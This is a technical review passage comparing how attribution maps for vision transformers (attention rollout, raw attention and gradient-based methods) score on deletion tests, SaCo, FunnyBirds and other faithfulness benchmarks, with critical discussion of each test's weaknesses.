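Covert and colleagues measured the distance between a classifier's predicted probabilities on complete and incomplete images. With most removal methods, the predictions stayed close when less than a quarter of the patches were missing. Beyond that, they diverged for classifiers that hadn't been fine-tuned on incomplete images, even with attention masking, which has the same effect as dropping tokens. After fine-tuning, masking attention and setting patches to zero worked equally well. This suggests that training on incomplete images matters more than how the patches are removed.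 Deletion and insertion tests run all the way to an empty image, so they include the range in which an ordinary classifier becomes unreliable.

Fine-tuning has a cost of its own. If f is the original classifier and x_s the visible part of the image, the ideal fine-tuned copy g outputs

g(x_s) = E[f(x) | x_s],

the original's average prediction over all complete images that contain the visible part. Consider the classifier that recognises boats only by the water. With the water masked and the hull visible, most complete images that match would contain water, so the copy would still answer "boat". It has learned to use the hull as a sign of water, which the original never did. A test on this copy would penalise a correct map of the water and give the hull credit for evidence that the original ignores. How often this happens on real images is unknown, but it means that the fine-tuned test measures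 partly what the patches reveal and partly what the original model uses.

Another answer to the objection is to remove the top-scored regions from all training and test images, retrain the classifier on them, and measure its accuracy. The classifier is then trained on the same kind of altered images it is tested on. But it can learn from the shape of the hole, such as a boat-shaped gap where a boat was removed. When Covert and colleagues tried this, several methods overtook the learned Shapley values. They then retrained without position vectors, so that the model had no information about where the gaps were. Removing the patches that the learned Shapley values scored highest again reduced accuracy fastest when only a few patches were missing.

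### How the fill value reorders the methods

Where experimenters replace pixels instead of dropping tokens, they have to choose a fill value. Picard and colleagues showed that this choice affects the ranking of methods even for a linear model, which multiplies each pixel x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. Replacing a pixel with the value m lowers the output by

w_i (x_i − m).

Suppose two pixels have weights of 3 and 1 and brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.9. If the fill value is black (m = 0), removing them lowers the output by 1.8 and 0.9, so the best map ranks the first pixel higher. Changing only the fill value, to mid-grey (m = 0.5), makes the drops 0.3 and 0.4, so the best map ranks the second pixel higher.

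For black fill, Picard and colleagues proved that the best ranking follows w_i x_i, the pixel's weight times its brightness, which RISE and several other methods produce. If the experimenter adds random noise to the pixel instead, only the weight matters. They conclude that plain gradients, which rank by weight, are then optimal. But their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it brightens every pixel on average. Removing the lowest weights first would therefore give the smallest deletion area, the reverse of what they state. Their main point still holds, because the best ranking depends on the fill.

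One study computed deletion scores on ResNet-50 for more than 15 attribution methods, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and eleven fill values, including black, the mean colour, noise and shuffled pixels. The order of the methods changed greatly from one fill to another. The insertion ranking was much more stable, because about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far from anything in the training data. This is worrying because the score then depended largely on how quickly a method's inserted pixels made the image resemble the training data.

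They repeated the experiment on a vision transformer with 16-pixel patches, using nine fill values and 6,000 attribution maps. The deletion ranking was as unreliable as on ResNet-50, and the insertion ranking, which had been stable there, now varied somewhat too. They suspect the difference comes from the architecture and training. They do not name raw attention or rollout among their methods, so the experiment doesn't show how much changing the fill value would affect these two maps.

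Other researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion area from the insertion area to get a more stable measure, but Picard and colleagues found that on ResNet-50 the rankings from this measure also changed with the fill. The faithfulness score in *What Helps—and What Hurts* is the same kind of difference, measured with zero fill only. Its large gap on two-class images has a plausible cause other than the fill, but its small differences between class-specific methods might not hold with a different fill.

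None of the fixed fills that Picard and colleagues tried both removed information well and kept the image close to the training data. Some researchers therefore fill the removed region with a generative model. In *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025) use an image generator to make the top-scored 10 to 50 per cent of patches look like the classifier's second-choice class, then check whether the classifier switches to that class.

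Cohen and colleagues report that ordinary pixel deletion often failed to separate real maps from random ones on all four networks they tested, including ViT-Base. *Sparse but Not Simpler*, however, found a clear gap on a vision transformer. Cohen and colleagues' version of the test probably failed because it counts a change to any other class as a success, and random damage can also cause such a change.

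Generated fills can make a faithful map fail the deletion test, especially when the classifier relies on spurious cues. Picard and colleagues describe a model that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map highlights the snow, but because the surroundings are wintry, the generator fills the gap with more snow and the model's evidence stays in the image.

### Why rollout and raw attention change places

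The 2021 and 2022 experiments both used ViT-Base, and Covert and colleagues took their rollout code from Chefer and colleagues, so different software is unlikely to have caused the disagreement. Covert and colleagues describe rollout as summing the heads, but this is probably loose wording, because the formula of Chefer and colleagues averages them. Summing them would reduce the skip connection's share from a half to one thirteenth.

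The remaining differences are as follows:

| | Chefer and colleagues | Covert and colleagues | Tested as a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit removed | Pixels | Patches | No |
| Removal | Masked in the image | Attention masking | No |
| Classifier | Unchanged | Fine-tuned on incomplete images | Partly |
| Measure | Accuracy, 10 to 90 per cent removed | Probability, whole range | No |
| Images | 1,000 classes | 2, 10 or 37 classes | Partly |

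Whether the tests use pixels or patches is unlikely to matter much. Rollout and raw attention maps both start as a grid of patch scores, so high-scoring pixels form blocks roughly the size of patches.

Covert and colleagues used the most varied images. Last-layer attention scored better on photographs of objects and pets and on X-rays, so its lead doesn't depend on one collection. But each of these collections has far fewer than 1,000 classes, and telling a few classes apart takes less evidence. They also repeated the ImageNette test with a classifier trained on incomplete images from the start. Last-layer attention scored better again, with a deletion area of 0.839 against 0.903. This rules out the fine-tuning step as the cause, but not training on incomplete images, which both classifiers had. Testing a classifier never trained on incomplete images in the same way would settle the point,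 but Covert and colleagues report no attribution scores for one.

Deletion results on ImageNette varied somewhat with model size. Last-layer attention and rollout effectively tied on ViT-Tiny, with deletion areas of 0.702 and 0.698, but had areas of 0.706 and 0.814 on ViT-Small. On ViT-Large the areas were 0.896 and 0.928, both fairly close to the random score of 0.956.

The range of removal may matter more than the table suggests. Covert and colleagues' classifier stays confident until the image is nearly empty, so their areas under the curve depend mostly on the last few patches. Chefer and colleagues stop at 90 per cent removed, when about 20 patches' worth of pixels remain, and an ordinary classifier with 1,000 classes loses accuracy much earlier. Covert and colleagues' test therefore depends mainly on the extremes of the ranking, while Chefer and colleagues' depends mainly on the middle.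 Rollout could order the middle better and still place a few useless patches at the top. This would explain the reversal without either study being wrong, but nobody has tested it.

Badisa and Channappayya (2024), in *Inpainting the Gaps*, came closest to a comparison under different conditions. They used ImageNet photographs with outlines of object parts, such as a head or a body, and had a generative network replace the parts with plausible background. The classifiers had no extra training on incomplete images. The areas are mean accuracies in per cent:

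| Model | Highest first: raw attention | Highest first: rollout | Lowest first: raw attention | Lowest first: rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 23.4 | 22.7 | 25.8 | 25.4 |
| ViT-Large | 24.1 | 22.2 | 23.9 | 24.6 |
| DINO | 21.4 | 22.0 | 26.9 | 24.6 |
| MAE | 28.8 | 28.1 | 26.7 | 27.8 |

On ViT-Base, rollout does slightly better than raw attention when the highest-scored parts are removed first and slightly worse when the lowest-scored are removed first. Both gaps are under one point, whereas Chefer and colleagues measured gaps of 4 and 7.5 points on the same kind of model. The gaps are smaller partly because an object has only a few parts, so different maps often remove them in the same order. Raw attention does better in both directions on DINO, while rollout does better in both on ViT-Large and on MAE, a model that learned by reconstructing hidden patches. The way a model was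 trained can therefore reverse which method does better, even when the images and the removal procedure stay the same.

On MAE, for both attention rollout and raw attention, accuracy was higher after removing the highest-scored parts of the image than after removing the lowest-scored parts. A random order would give equal accuracy in both cases, so neither map ranked the parts better than chance. Raw attention was also no better than chance on ViT-Large.

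Raw attention also beat rollout in *GLIMPSE* (2025), which tested a model that gives written answers to questions about images. With the top 15 per cent of patches removed, the deletion score (lower is better) was 0.813 for raw attention and 0.945 for rollout. The model is not a classifier, but the result is another reason not to assume that multiplying attention across all layers works better than using the last layer alone.

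## Tests of score size and sign, and of what gradients add

A deletion or insertion curve depends only on the order of a map's scores. Suppose one map gives three patches scores of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and another gives them 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32. Both maps rank the patches in the same order, so they get the same curve. But the first heatmap suggests that one patch decided the answer, while the second suggests that all three mattered about equally. Averaging over a whole curve can also hide that the brightest patch counts against the class. Two newer tests check the size and sign of the scores, and maps that combine attention with gradients do best in both.

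### Whether larger scores mean larger effects

Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient, or SaCo. The experimenter ranks the pixels by score and splits them into ten equal groups, then replaces one group at a time with the image's mean value, leaving the other nine intact, and records how far the probability of the predicted class drops. A deletion test removes the lowest-scored tenth only after all the other pixels, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing that tenth from an otherwise intact image.

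SaCo then compares every pair of groups. If the groups have total scores s_i ≥ s_j and cause drops d_i and d_j, the pair contributes

+(s_i − s_j) if d_i ≥ d_j
−(s_i − s_j) if d_i < d_j.

The coefficient is the sum of these contributions divided by the sum of their absolute values, so it runs from −1 to 1. For example, if three groups have scores of 5, 3 and 1 and drops of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2, the first group is correctly ranked above the other two, but the second is wrongly ranked above the third. SaCo is then (2 + 4 − 2) / 8 = 0.5. If the middle score were 1.5 instead of 3, the deletion curve would stay the same, but SaCo would rise to (3.5 + 4 − 0.5) / 8 = 0.875, because the scores of the wrongly ranked pair would differ by only 0.5 instead of 2.

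SaCo accounts for how far apart the scores are, but not how far apart the effects are. In the first example, drops of 0.21, 0.19 and 0.20 would also give 0.5. A map that puts its entire score on one group gets a perfect 1 if that group has the largest effect, even though the map contains no information about the other groups. A high SaCo therefore doesn't mean that scores are proportional to effects.

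Wu and colleagues tested ten methods on ImageNet and averaged the results over ViT-Base, ViT-Large and DeiT-B. The table's gradient-weighted rollout is a simpler successor to the gradient and relevance method. AttCAT combines tokens, their gradients and attention, then sums the results across layers. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a series of images running from blank to the photograph.

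| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Gradient and relevance method | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.29 |
| AttCAT | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Partial relevance propagation | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Rollout | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
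| Full relevance propagation | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Random maps scored close to zero, as expected. Rollout beat raw attention at every setting, though by only 0.02 with five groups. Most scores fell as the groups got smaller, probably because the effects of small groups are harder to tell apart. AttCAT was an exception, scoring below both attention maps with five groups but almost level with the best method with twenty. A SaCo ranking therefore holds only for the number of groups used.

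On four older measures that progressively remove parts of the image, random maps did about as well as established methods and sometimes better than the gradient and relevance method. Integrated Gradients came first on the three measures that remove the highest-scoring parts first and last on the one that removes the lowest-scoring parts first. In one photograph of a linnet, removing the top 30 per cent of pixels lowered the probability by more than 0.9 whether pixels were ranked by the gradient and relevance method, raw attention or random scores. Random maps may do well because, by that point, the damage to the image matters more than which pixels are missing.

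Not every deletion test has this fault. Covert and colleagues used a classifier trained to handle missing patches and found a clear gap between attention and random maps. SaCo avoids much of the problem by removing only one group at a time, or a tenth of the image when there are ten groups.

Wu and colleagues also found that SaCo's ranking of individual images correlated at only about 0.2 with the older measures, which correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. They take this as a sign that the older measures overlook faithfulness, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest, since a noisy measure would also correlate poorly with the others.

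### Whether the brightest region supports the answer

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested the sign of a score. They take the token x* whose score is furthest from zero, remove it, and compute

ΔC = p(x) − p(x without x*),

where p is the model's probability for its original answer. A positive score should go with a positive ΔC, because removing supporting evidence lowers the probability. A negative score should go with a negative ΔC. Opposite signs count as a violation. Raw attention and rollout never produce negative scores, so for them a violation means that the model became more confident after losing the most highlighted token.

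Four of the eight models in the experiment process only text. The other four answer questions about photographs, and none is a plain image classifier. Two of them, VisualBERT and LXMERT, are transformers, and their visual tokens are objects found by a separate detector instead of square patches. These are the violation rates for the two transformers, averaged over two collections of questions and three ways of removing a token:

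| Method | Violations |
|---|---|
| Input multiplied by gradient | 50.1% |
| Random scores | 46.8% |
| Raw attention, last layer | 45.4% |
| Rollout | 43.4% |
| Attention multiplied by value length | 42.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 41.9% |
| Attention multiplied by gradient, last layer | 28.7% |
| Gradient and relevance method | 26.5% |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 21.2% |

The token that raw attention or rollout highlighted most was barely more likely to support the answer than a token picked at random. Using gradients of the attention weights roughly halved the error rate, but using gradients of the input did not reliably help.

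Liu and colleagues then separated the gradient's sign from its size. On one of the visual question collections, attention alone had a violation rate of 40 per cent. Multiplying it by the gradient's sign alone lowered the rate to 27 per cent, by its size alone to 25 per cent, and by the complete gradient to 6 per cent. The sign therefore accounts for only part of the benefit. The 6 per cent figure probably comes from the simpler attention models in the study, because it is so far below the transformers' 28.7 per cent.

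It is unclear how far these rates carry over to ViT-Base. Removing one of its 196 patches may change the probability so little that the sign of the change is mostly noise, whereas a question can be mostly about a single detected object.

### What a gradient adds to an attention weight

The last attention layer shows why gradients help. A head there adds Σ_j α_j f(x_j) to the CLS token, where α_j is the attention weight on patch j and f(x_j) is the patch's transformed value vector. Suppose for simplicity that the class score s is just the dot product of this sum with a class vector w. Then

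∂s/∂α_j = w · f(x_j)
α_j × ∂s/∂α_j = α_j (w · f(x_j)).

The second line is exactly patch j's contribution to the score. So the gradient includes the length of the value vector, its direction relative to the class, and the sign, all of which the attention weight lacks. The hull adds 3 to the "boat" score and the wheels subtract 3, though both have an attention weight of 0.4. Their gradients are 7.5 and −7.5, and multiplying by the weights recovers 3 and −3. In a real transformer, a feed-forward layer and rescaling come between the attention layer and the score, so the product only approximates the contribution, based on the effect of small changes.

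Chefer and colleagues combine this gradient with relevance. Relevance starts as 1 for the chosen class and 0 for all others, and passes backwards through the network. At a linear step with inputs x_j and weights w_ji, each input receives

R_j = Σ_i (x_j w_ji / Σ_k x_k w_ki) R_i,

where the sums include only positive products of input and weight. Two operations need an extra correction. Where attention weights multiply values, the total relevance would otherwise change, and at a skip connection the two branches can receive huge shares of opposite sign that cancel. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares in both places to keep the total fixed.

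For each layer b, counted from the output, this gives a table of relevance R_b and a table of gradients ∇A_b, both the same size as the attention matrix. The method then computes

Ā_b = I + mean over heads of (∇A_b ⊙ R_b)⁺
C = Ā₁ Ā₂ … Ā_B.

The symbol ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and ⁺ sets negative results to zero. The CLS row of C is the heatmap. Rollout has the same form but uses the attention weights in place of the product of gradient and relevance. Setting negative values to zero makes the wheels dark, so they no longer look like evidence for "boat", but the heatmap doesn't show whether they are evidence against it.

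Chefer and colleagues also measured what each part contributes on ViT-Base. The figures below are percentages, and the last column is the lowest-first area minus the highest-first area.

| Version | Overlap with outlines | Highest first | Lowest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 62.0 | 17.0 | 54.2 | 37.1 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 59.9 | 18.2 | 52.9 | 34.7 |
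| Only the layer nearest the output | 59.9 | 18.0 | 52.4 | 34.4 |
| Only one layer near the input | 39.1 | 27.3 | 37.4 | 10.1 |

In the same deletion test, the difference was 22 for raw attention and 33 for rollout. Adding gradients and relevance raised it by 13 points when only the last layer was used, but by only 4 when all layers were multiplied together. Gradients and relevance therefore seem to recover much of the same information as multiplying the layers.

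SaCo gives a different picture. Wu and colleagues compared four maps that use attention with or without gradients:

| | Attention only | Attention and gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Here gradients add about 0.2 in both rows, and using all layers adds only 0.06 to 0.08. The gradient and relevance method, which both studies tested, beats rollout by 12 per cent on the deletion difference and by 59 per cent on SaCo. The studies' models differ slightly, but that can hardly explain such a large gap.

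Clipping may explain some of the gain. Setting negative values to zero can leave large parts of the map with nearly equal scores, and SaCo barely penalizes misordering groups whose scores are that close. Rollout gives every patch a positive score, so more of its misorderings can be penalized. None of the ten methods was a rollout map with its low scores set to zero, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from gradients and how much from zeroing the background.

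### Adding token lengths and directions

If the gradient already contains the value vector, measuring that vector separately should add little. TokenTM, a method that Wu, Duan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Token Transformation Matters*, allows a check. For each token x_j, it compares the vector before and after the value and output matrices have transformed it into x̃_j:

W_j = (‖x̃_j‖ / ‖x_j‖) × exp(cos(x_j, x̃_j)) / Σ_k exp(cos(x_k, x̃_k)).

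The first factor measures how much the token grew, and the second measures how well it kept its direction. TokenTM multiplies each attention weight by W_j and by the positive part of its gradient, averages the heads and adds the identity. Unlike rollout, it also includes a matrix, I + W, for every feed-forward layer. It then multiplies all these matrices together, starting from the lengths of the input tokens.

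On ViT-Base and ImageNet, the parts of the method contributed as follows:

| Version | Highest first | Lowest first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-weighted attention on the input tokens only | 32.0 | 44.9 | 13.0 |
| Multiplied across all layers | 17.0 | 55.3 | 38.3 |
| With token lengths | 16.3 | 55.0 | 38.8 |
| With token lengths and directions | 16.2 | 55.4 | 39.2 |

Lengths and directions together add one point out of 39. Liu and colleagues also found a small effect in a test without gradients, where multiplying attention by the length of the value vector lowered violations only from 45.4 to 42.3 per cent. These two experiments suggest that ignoring value lengths is, by itself, a small part of the problem with attention maps, although in theory it can make a map badly wrong.

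The formula may also underestimate what the tokens could contribute. The direction factors sum to one over 197 tokens, so they average about 0.005 and give the transformed tokens very little weight next to the identity. For small ε, (I + εM₁)(I + εM₂) is almost I + ε(M₁ + M₂), so multiplying such layers is close to adding them.

*Token Transformation Matters* also has a useful comparison with plain rollout. These are the differences between the two deletion areas on DeiT, for ImageNet and for two collections of small pictures with 10 and 100 classes:

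| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TokenTM | 42.4 | 37.8 | 38.7 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 41.7 | 33.9 | 34.6 |
| Rollout | 10.9 | 22.0 | 16.4 |
| Raw attention, last layer | 23.3 | 11.3 | 8.6 |

The ranking of raw attention and rollout reverses again, this time between image collections. Gradient-weighted rollout does much better than both in every column. Its lead was small in a separate test on ViT-Large, where removing the pixels it scored highest lowered the predicted probability by 0.699 on average, compared with 0.689 for plain rollout and 0.655 for raw attention.

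### Leaving out the early layers

Mehri and colleagues changed how the layers are combined. Their method, SkipPLUS, treats the tokens that enter a middle layer as if they were the input, computes an attribution map for the rest of the network, and repeats this from every later layer. It then adds up the maps:

map = Σ A(f_l)(x_l), for l from m to L − 1.

Here A is any attribution method, f_l is the network from layer l onwards, x_l is the input to that layer, and m is half the number of layers L. With twelve layers numbered from 0, the sum omits starting layers 0 to 5.

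They had noticed that maps traced all the way down to the first layers were noisy. Multiplying many small numbers can also shrink the scores to almost nothing. Plain rollout can't lose all its scores this way, because its rows sum to one, but a variant that set negative contributions to zero before multiplying gave almost blank maps on a ViT-Base and did worse than random. Adding instead of multiplying avoids this problem, but it brings back an assumption that rollout was meant to remove, that a token halfway up the network still stands for the patch where it started.

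The assumption seems to do little harm in practice. The best combination was SkipPLUS with DecompX, a method from language processing that traces each token's contribution forwards to the class score without gradients. It beat gradient-weighted rollout on deletion and on agreement with object outlines. It also led on insertion, except on EVA Large, a bigger transformer, where it was close to the best. The tests removed patches completely instead of painting over them. On EVA Large, gradient-weighted rollout fell behind Grad-CAM, so its good results on ViT-Base and DeiT don't carry over to every vision transformer.

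### Passing relevance through the softmax

AttnLRP sends relevance back through the attention calculation itself. As Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, half of the relevance at the product of attention weights and values goes to the weights and half to the values. The part that reaches the weights continues through the softmax to the scores Z_ij from which the model computed them. Inserting the derivative of the softmax into the published rule gives

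R(Z_ij) = Z_ij × (R(A_ij) − A_ij Σ_k R(A_ik)).

A patch's attention score gets credit only if its attention weight received more than its proportional share of the relevance. Unlike rollout, AttnLRP can explain both why the model attended to a patch and what information it took from that patch.

On 1,000 ImageNet images and ViT-Base, AttnLRP's highest-scored pixel fell inside the object's box 83 per cent of the time and rollout's 64 per cent. A random point does so 61 per cent of the time. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, report a similar comparison that also includes attention multiplied by gradients:

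| Method | ViT-Base | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Attention and gradients | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| HiLRP | 0.70 | 0.90 |

The two papers share several authors and many scores, so the second does not independently confirm the first. In these tests, both papers measure localisation, not faithfulness.

*Does Explainability Transfer?* was less successful at measuring faithfulness. It reports the correlation between the scores of successive batches of pixels and the change in output when those pixels are covered. On ViT-Base, rollout had the lowest correlation of thirteen methods, −0.12, compared with −0.03 for AttnLRP and 0.09 for RISE, the highest. On a second measure, Faithfulness Correlation, every method scored close to zero on every network.

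*HiLRP* attributes this to modern transformers hardly reacting when part of an image is missing. The test settings are at least as likely a cause. Each trial covered 224 pixels, less than half a per cent of the image, and each correlation came from only 20 trials. A correlation computed from 20 pairs of unrelated numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.23, which is also the spread that both papers found between images. The scores were also near zero on ResNet-50, which is not a transformer. These results are not evidence for or against rollout.

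Relevance methods, unlike rollout, are also designed to produce scores that add up to the class score. AttnLRP achieves this only in part. If all the scores Z_ij in a row are equal, the formula above sums to zero regardless of the incoming relevance. In an ablation in *HiLRP*, AttnLRP retained 0.29 of the total. Treating the attention weights as fixed and sending all relevance through the values retained 0.82 but located objects less well on ViT-Base.

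### Is rollout wrong, or do the tests favour gradients?

These gains call for some caution because gradient-based methods resemble the tests used to rank them. Gradients and deletion tests both measure how the class score responds to a change, though the change is small for a gradient and large for a deletion test.

But the tests do not simply favour gradients, since some maps that use them do poorly. Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM scored below rollout on SaCo, and multiplying the input by its gradient produced more sign errors than random scores. On a small vision transformer that classifies wafer maps, Jia and colleagues measured a deletion area of 0.211 for rollout and 0.367 for last-layer attention, and Grad-CAM did worse than both. Methods that need no gradients have also ranked first, including DecompX with SkipPLUS and the learned Shapley values of Covert and colleagues.

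Grad-CAM scored only 0.11 on SaCo, although on these transformers it starts from last-layer attention and gradients, just like the gradient-weighted map that scored 0.38. Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all positions before using them, which leaves one weight per head and discards the information about individual patches. It helps to know how the content of each patch affects the class, and the gradient of each attention weight estimates that with little computation.

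Part of the gain still isn't evidence against rollout. Rollout estimates how information from the patches mixes on its way to the CLS token, regardless of which class the model chooses. A map made for one class should predict that class's probability better, even if rollout estimates the mixing correctly.

For DeiT on ImageNet, the difference between the deletion areas was 23.3 for raw attention from the last layer alone and 10.9 for rollout, which multiplies all layers together. Neither method uses gradients or the class, so a preference for gradients can't explain the gap. On that model, the multiplication seems to have lost information about the decision that was still present in the last layer's weights.

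## Experiments in which the evidence or the model is controlled

Nobody knows in advance which patches of an ordinary photograph a classifier relies on, and blacking out patches to find out can itself disrupt its predictions. Some researchers therefore construct images in which they can remove a piece of evidence cleanly or know where it lies. Others alter the model, or change the image very slightly, and check how the attention map changes. These experiments allow firmer conclusions about cause than most deletion tests, but the images or models often differ from the ones people want to explain.

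### Birds made of five parts

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) rendered 50,500 pictures of cartoon birds. Every bird has the same neutral body plus a beak, eyes, wings, feet and a tail. They drew 4 kinds of beaks, 3 of eyes, 6 of wings, 4 of feet and 9 of tails, which allow 2,592 combinations. Fifty of these combinations, picked at random, are the classes. Background objects, lighting and viewpoint vary from picture to picture.

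The program removes the beak by rendering the same scene again without it, which leaves no black square or hole. A bird with no beak could still be unfamiliar to the classifier, so it was trained with a random number of parts removed from half of the pictures. An incomplete bird may fit several classes, so training treated every class that contains the remaining parts as equally correct.

The measured importance of a part is the drop in the class score when the part is removed. If a bird's score falls from 10 to 4 without its tail and from 10 to 9 without its feet, the tail has an importance of 6 and the feet 1. The part's importance in the heatmap is the sum of the heatmap scores inside a slightly widened outline of the part.

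The correctness score is the rank correlation between these two lists of five numbers, averaged over 500 test pictures and rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation. The completeness tests use the parts that hold more than a set share of the heatmap's total. They measure whether these parts are enough to identify the class, whether keeping only them preserves the prediction, whether removing them changes it, and whether the map leaves out things that don't matter. The contrastivity test uses two other classes, each sharing a different pair of parts with the bird, and measures whether the map for each class favours the pair that class shares.

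These are the results for ViT-Base, which classified 98 per cent of the test birds correctly:

| Method | Completeness | Correctness | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient and relevance method | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute values | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| RISE | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Rollout | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.48 |
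| Input multiplied by gradient | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.90 | – | – |

Rollout's correctness of 0.76 corresponds to an average rank correlation of 0.52, so it carries information about which parts drive the class score. It scores slightly higher than the gradient and relevance method here, but Hesse and colleagues found that retraining ViT-Base changed the correctness of two other methods by 0.02 and 0.03, so rollout's small lead could easily reverse.

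The gradient and relevance method looks better than rollout on completeness. Keeping only the parts it marks preserved the prediction for 92 per cent of birds, compared with 80 per cent for rollout. But retraining changed scores on this check by 11 or 12 points for the two methods tested, so results from one trained model are weak evidence for a 12-point gap.

Rollout is class-agnostic, so Hesse and colleagues could not compute its contrastivity score and entered 0, whereas random scores would get about 0.5. The 0 lowers rollout's overall average to 0.52, against 0.86 for the gradient and relevance method. On completeness and correctness alone, rollout averages 0.79, level with RISE, and the gradient and relevance method averages 0.82. Rollout's low overall rank therefore comes almost entirely from its being class-agnostic, a limitation known before the experiment.

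Another problem is that adding up scores inside an outline favours large parts. The comparison doesn't include a heatmap with the same score everywhere. This uninformative map would rank the parts by area, so it would do better than 0.5 if big tails and wings also matter most to the classifier.

Removing one part at a time can also understate how much the model relies on each part. If a bird's wings and tail each identify the class, removing either may barely change the score, although the model uses both. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that the test treats parts as if the model processed them independently.

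Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński (2024), in *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks*, found an error in the published code for one of the other models, ProtoPNet, which explains its answers by pointing to similar patches in training images. Fixing the error raised ProtoPNet's correctness from 0.24 to 0.75. Replacing the boxes around the matching patches with the finer similarity maps behind them raised it to 0.83. Together, the changes moved ProtoPNet from the lowest computed score among the original 24 combinations of model and method to above the highest. The correction shows how much a score can depend on the step that converts an explanation into part scores, though it doesn't concern ViT-Base or rollout.

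### Planted shortcuts

FunnyBirds gives good causal evidence because removing a part changes nothing else in the scene. But its backgrounds contain no information about the class, and ViT-Base learned to ignore them. The test therefore can't show whether rollout would reveal that a classifier recognises boats by the water.

A planted shortcut can test whether a map shows what drives the decision. The experimenter adds, for example, a small yellow square to every training picture of one class, trains the classifier, and checks that adding the square to another picture changes the classifier's answer. This check is needed because the model may ignore the square. If the answer changes, a faithful map should highlight the square.

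A conspicuous square might attract attention whether or not the model uses it, so the experiment also needs a second classifier, trained on pictures in which the same square appears at random in all classes. If the heatmap highlights the square equally strongly in both models, it is probably doing so because the square stands out, and its success on the first model is little evidence that it tracks what drives the decision. This design establishes which cue caused the answer. The results may carry over less well to real shortcuts such as water or snow, which are spread over many patches and harder to separate from the object.

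### Controlled removal on photographs

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, brought the one-part-at-a-time test to ImageNet. They divided each photograph into 16 squares, blanked one at a time, and compared the drop in the class score for each square with the heatmap's total there. Before the test, they fine-tuned the classifier on images, half of which had one random square blanked in the same way as in the test. Because the blanked area is a square in a random position, it can't reveal the class as a boat-shaped hole could.

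On ViT-Base, rollout ranked in the middle, while the gradient and relevance method tied for first with a version of Integrated Gradients. This only loosely matches the bird results, where rollout was near the top for correctness.

Both tests also covered ResNet-50, so they can be compared more directly on that network. Based on the published scores of 19 methods, the rank correlation between the bird test and the photograph test is about 0.67. Results on rendered birds are therefore a fair but far from complete guide to which methods do well on photographs, at least for ResNet-50.

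The scores on photographs were also much lower. The best standard method on ResNet-50 reached a rank correlation of 0.25, and methods generally did worse on ViT-Base. Part of the reason may be that most of the 16 squares in a photograph hardly affect the answer, so their true order is close to arbitrary. Even so, the rank correlation of 0.52 on cartoon birds is a poor guide to scores on ImageNet.

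Controlled removal seems to solve one problem with ordinary deletion tests, which is that the ranking of methods can depend on the fill value. Picard and colleagues found that changing the fill reordered the methods, but Hesse and colleagues found nearly the same ranking on ResNet-50 with a constant, random or blurred fill, with rank correlations of 0.99 and 0.96. Their classifier had trained on each fill, and only a sixteenth of the image was missing at any time. However, the test evaluates explanations of a fine-tuned copy, not the original model. The copy was fairly close to the original. Their probabilities for the correct class differed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.13 between ResNet-50 and a different network.

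### Four photographs in one picture

Researchers can also determine where the evidence lies by pasting photographs of different classes into a grid. If the top left cell contains a lion and the other three contain a forklift, a clock and a swan, the evidence for "lion" should be in the top left. The usual score is the share of the heatmap's positive total that falls in the correct cell, averaged over the four classes.

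Raw attention and rollout have a fixed score on this test. Let s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄ be the shares of the map in the four cells. The map is the same for every class, so the average is

(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄) / 4 = 1/4.

Any class-agnostic map scores 25 per cent on any model, even if the map finds every object perfectly. A uniform map also scores 25 per cent.

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2023), in *Holistically Explainable Vision Transformers*, included both attention maps in a test on 250 such grids. Their models were B-cos transformers, which are built so that each class score is exactly a weighted sum of the input values, with weights that the network computes afresh for every image:

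y_k = Σ_i W_ki(x) x_i.

Each term is one input value's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. These built-in explanations scored 2.47 times as high as rollout, the best of the general-purpose methods. Rollout's score is fixed at 25 per cent, so the built-in explanations must have averaged about 62 per cent, and the other general-purpose methods no more than 25 per cent. Rollout's rank among the general-purpose methods is therefore not evidence that it found the right image.

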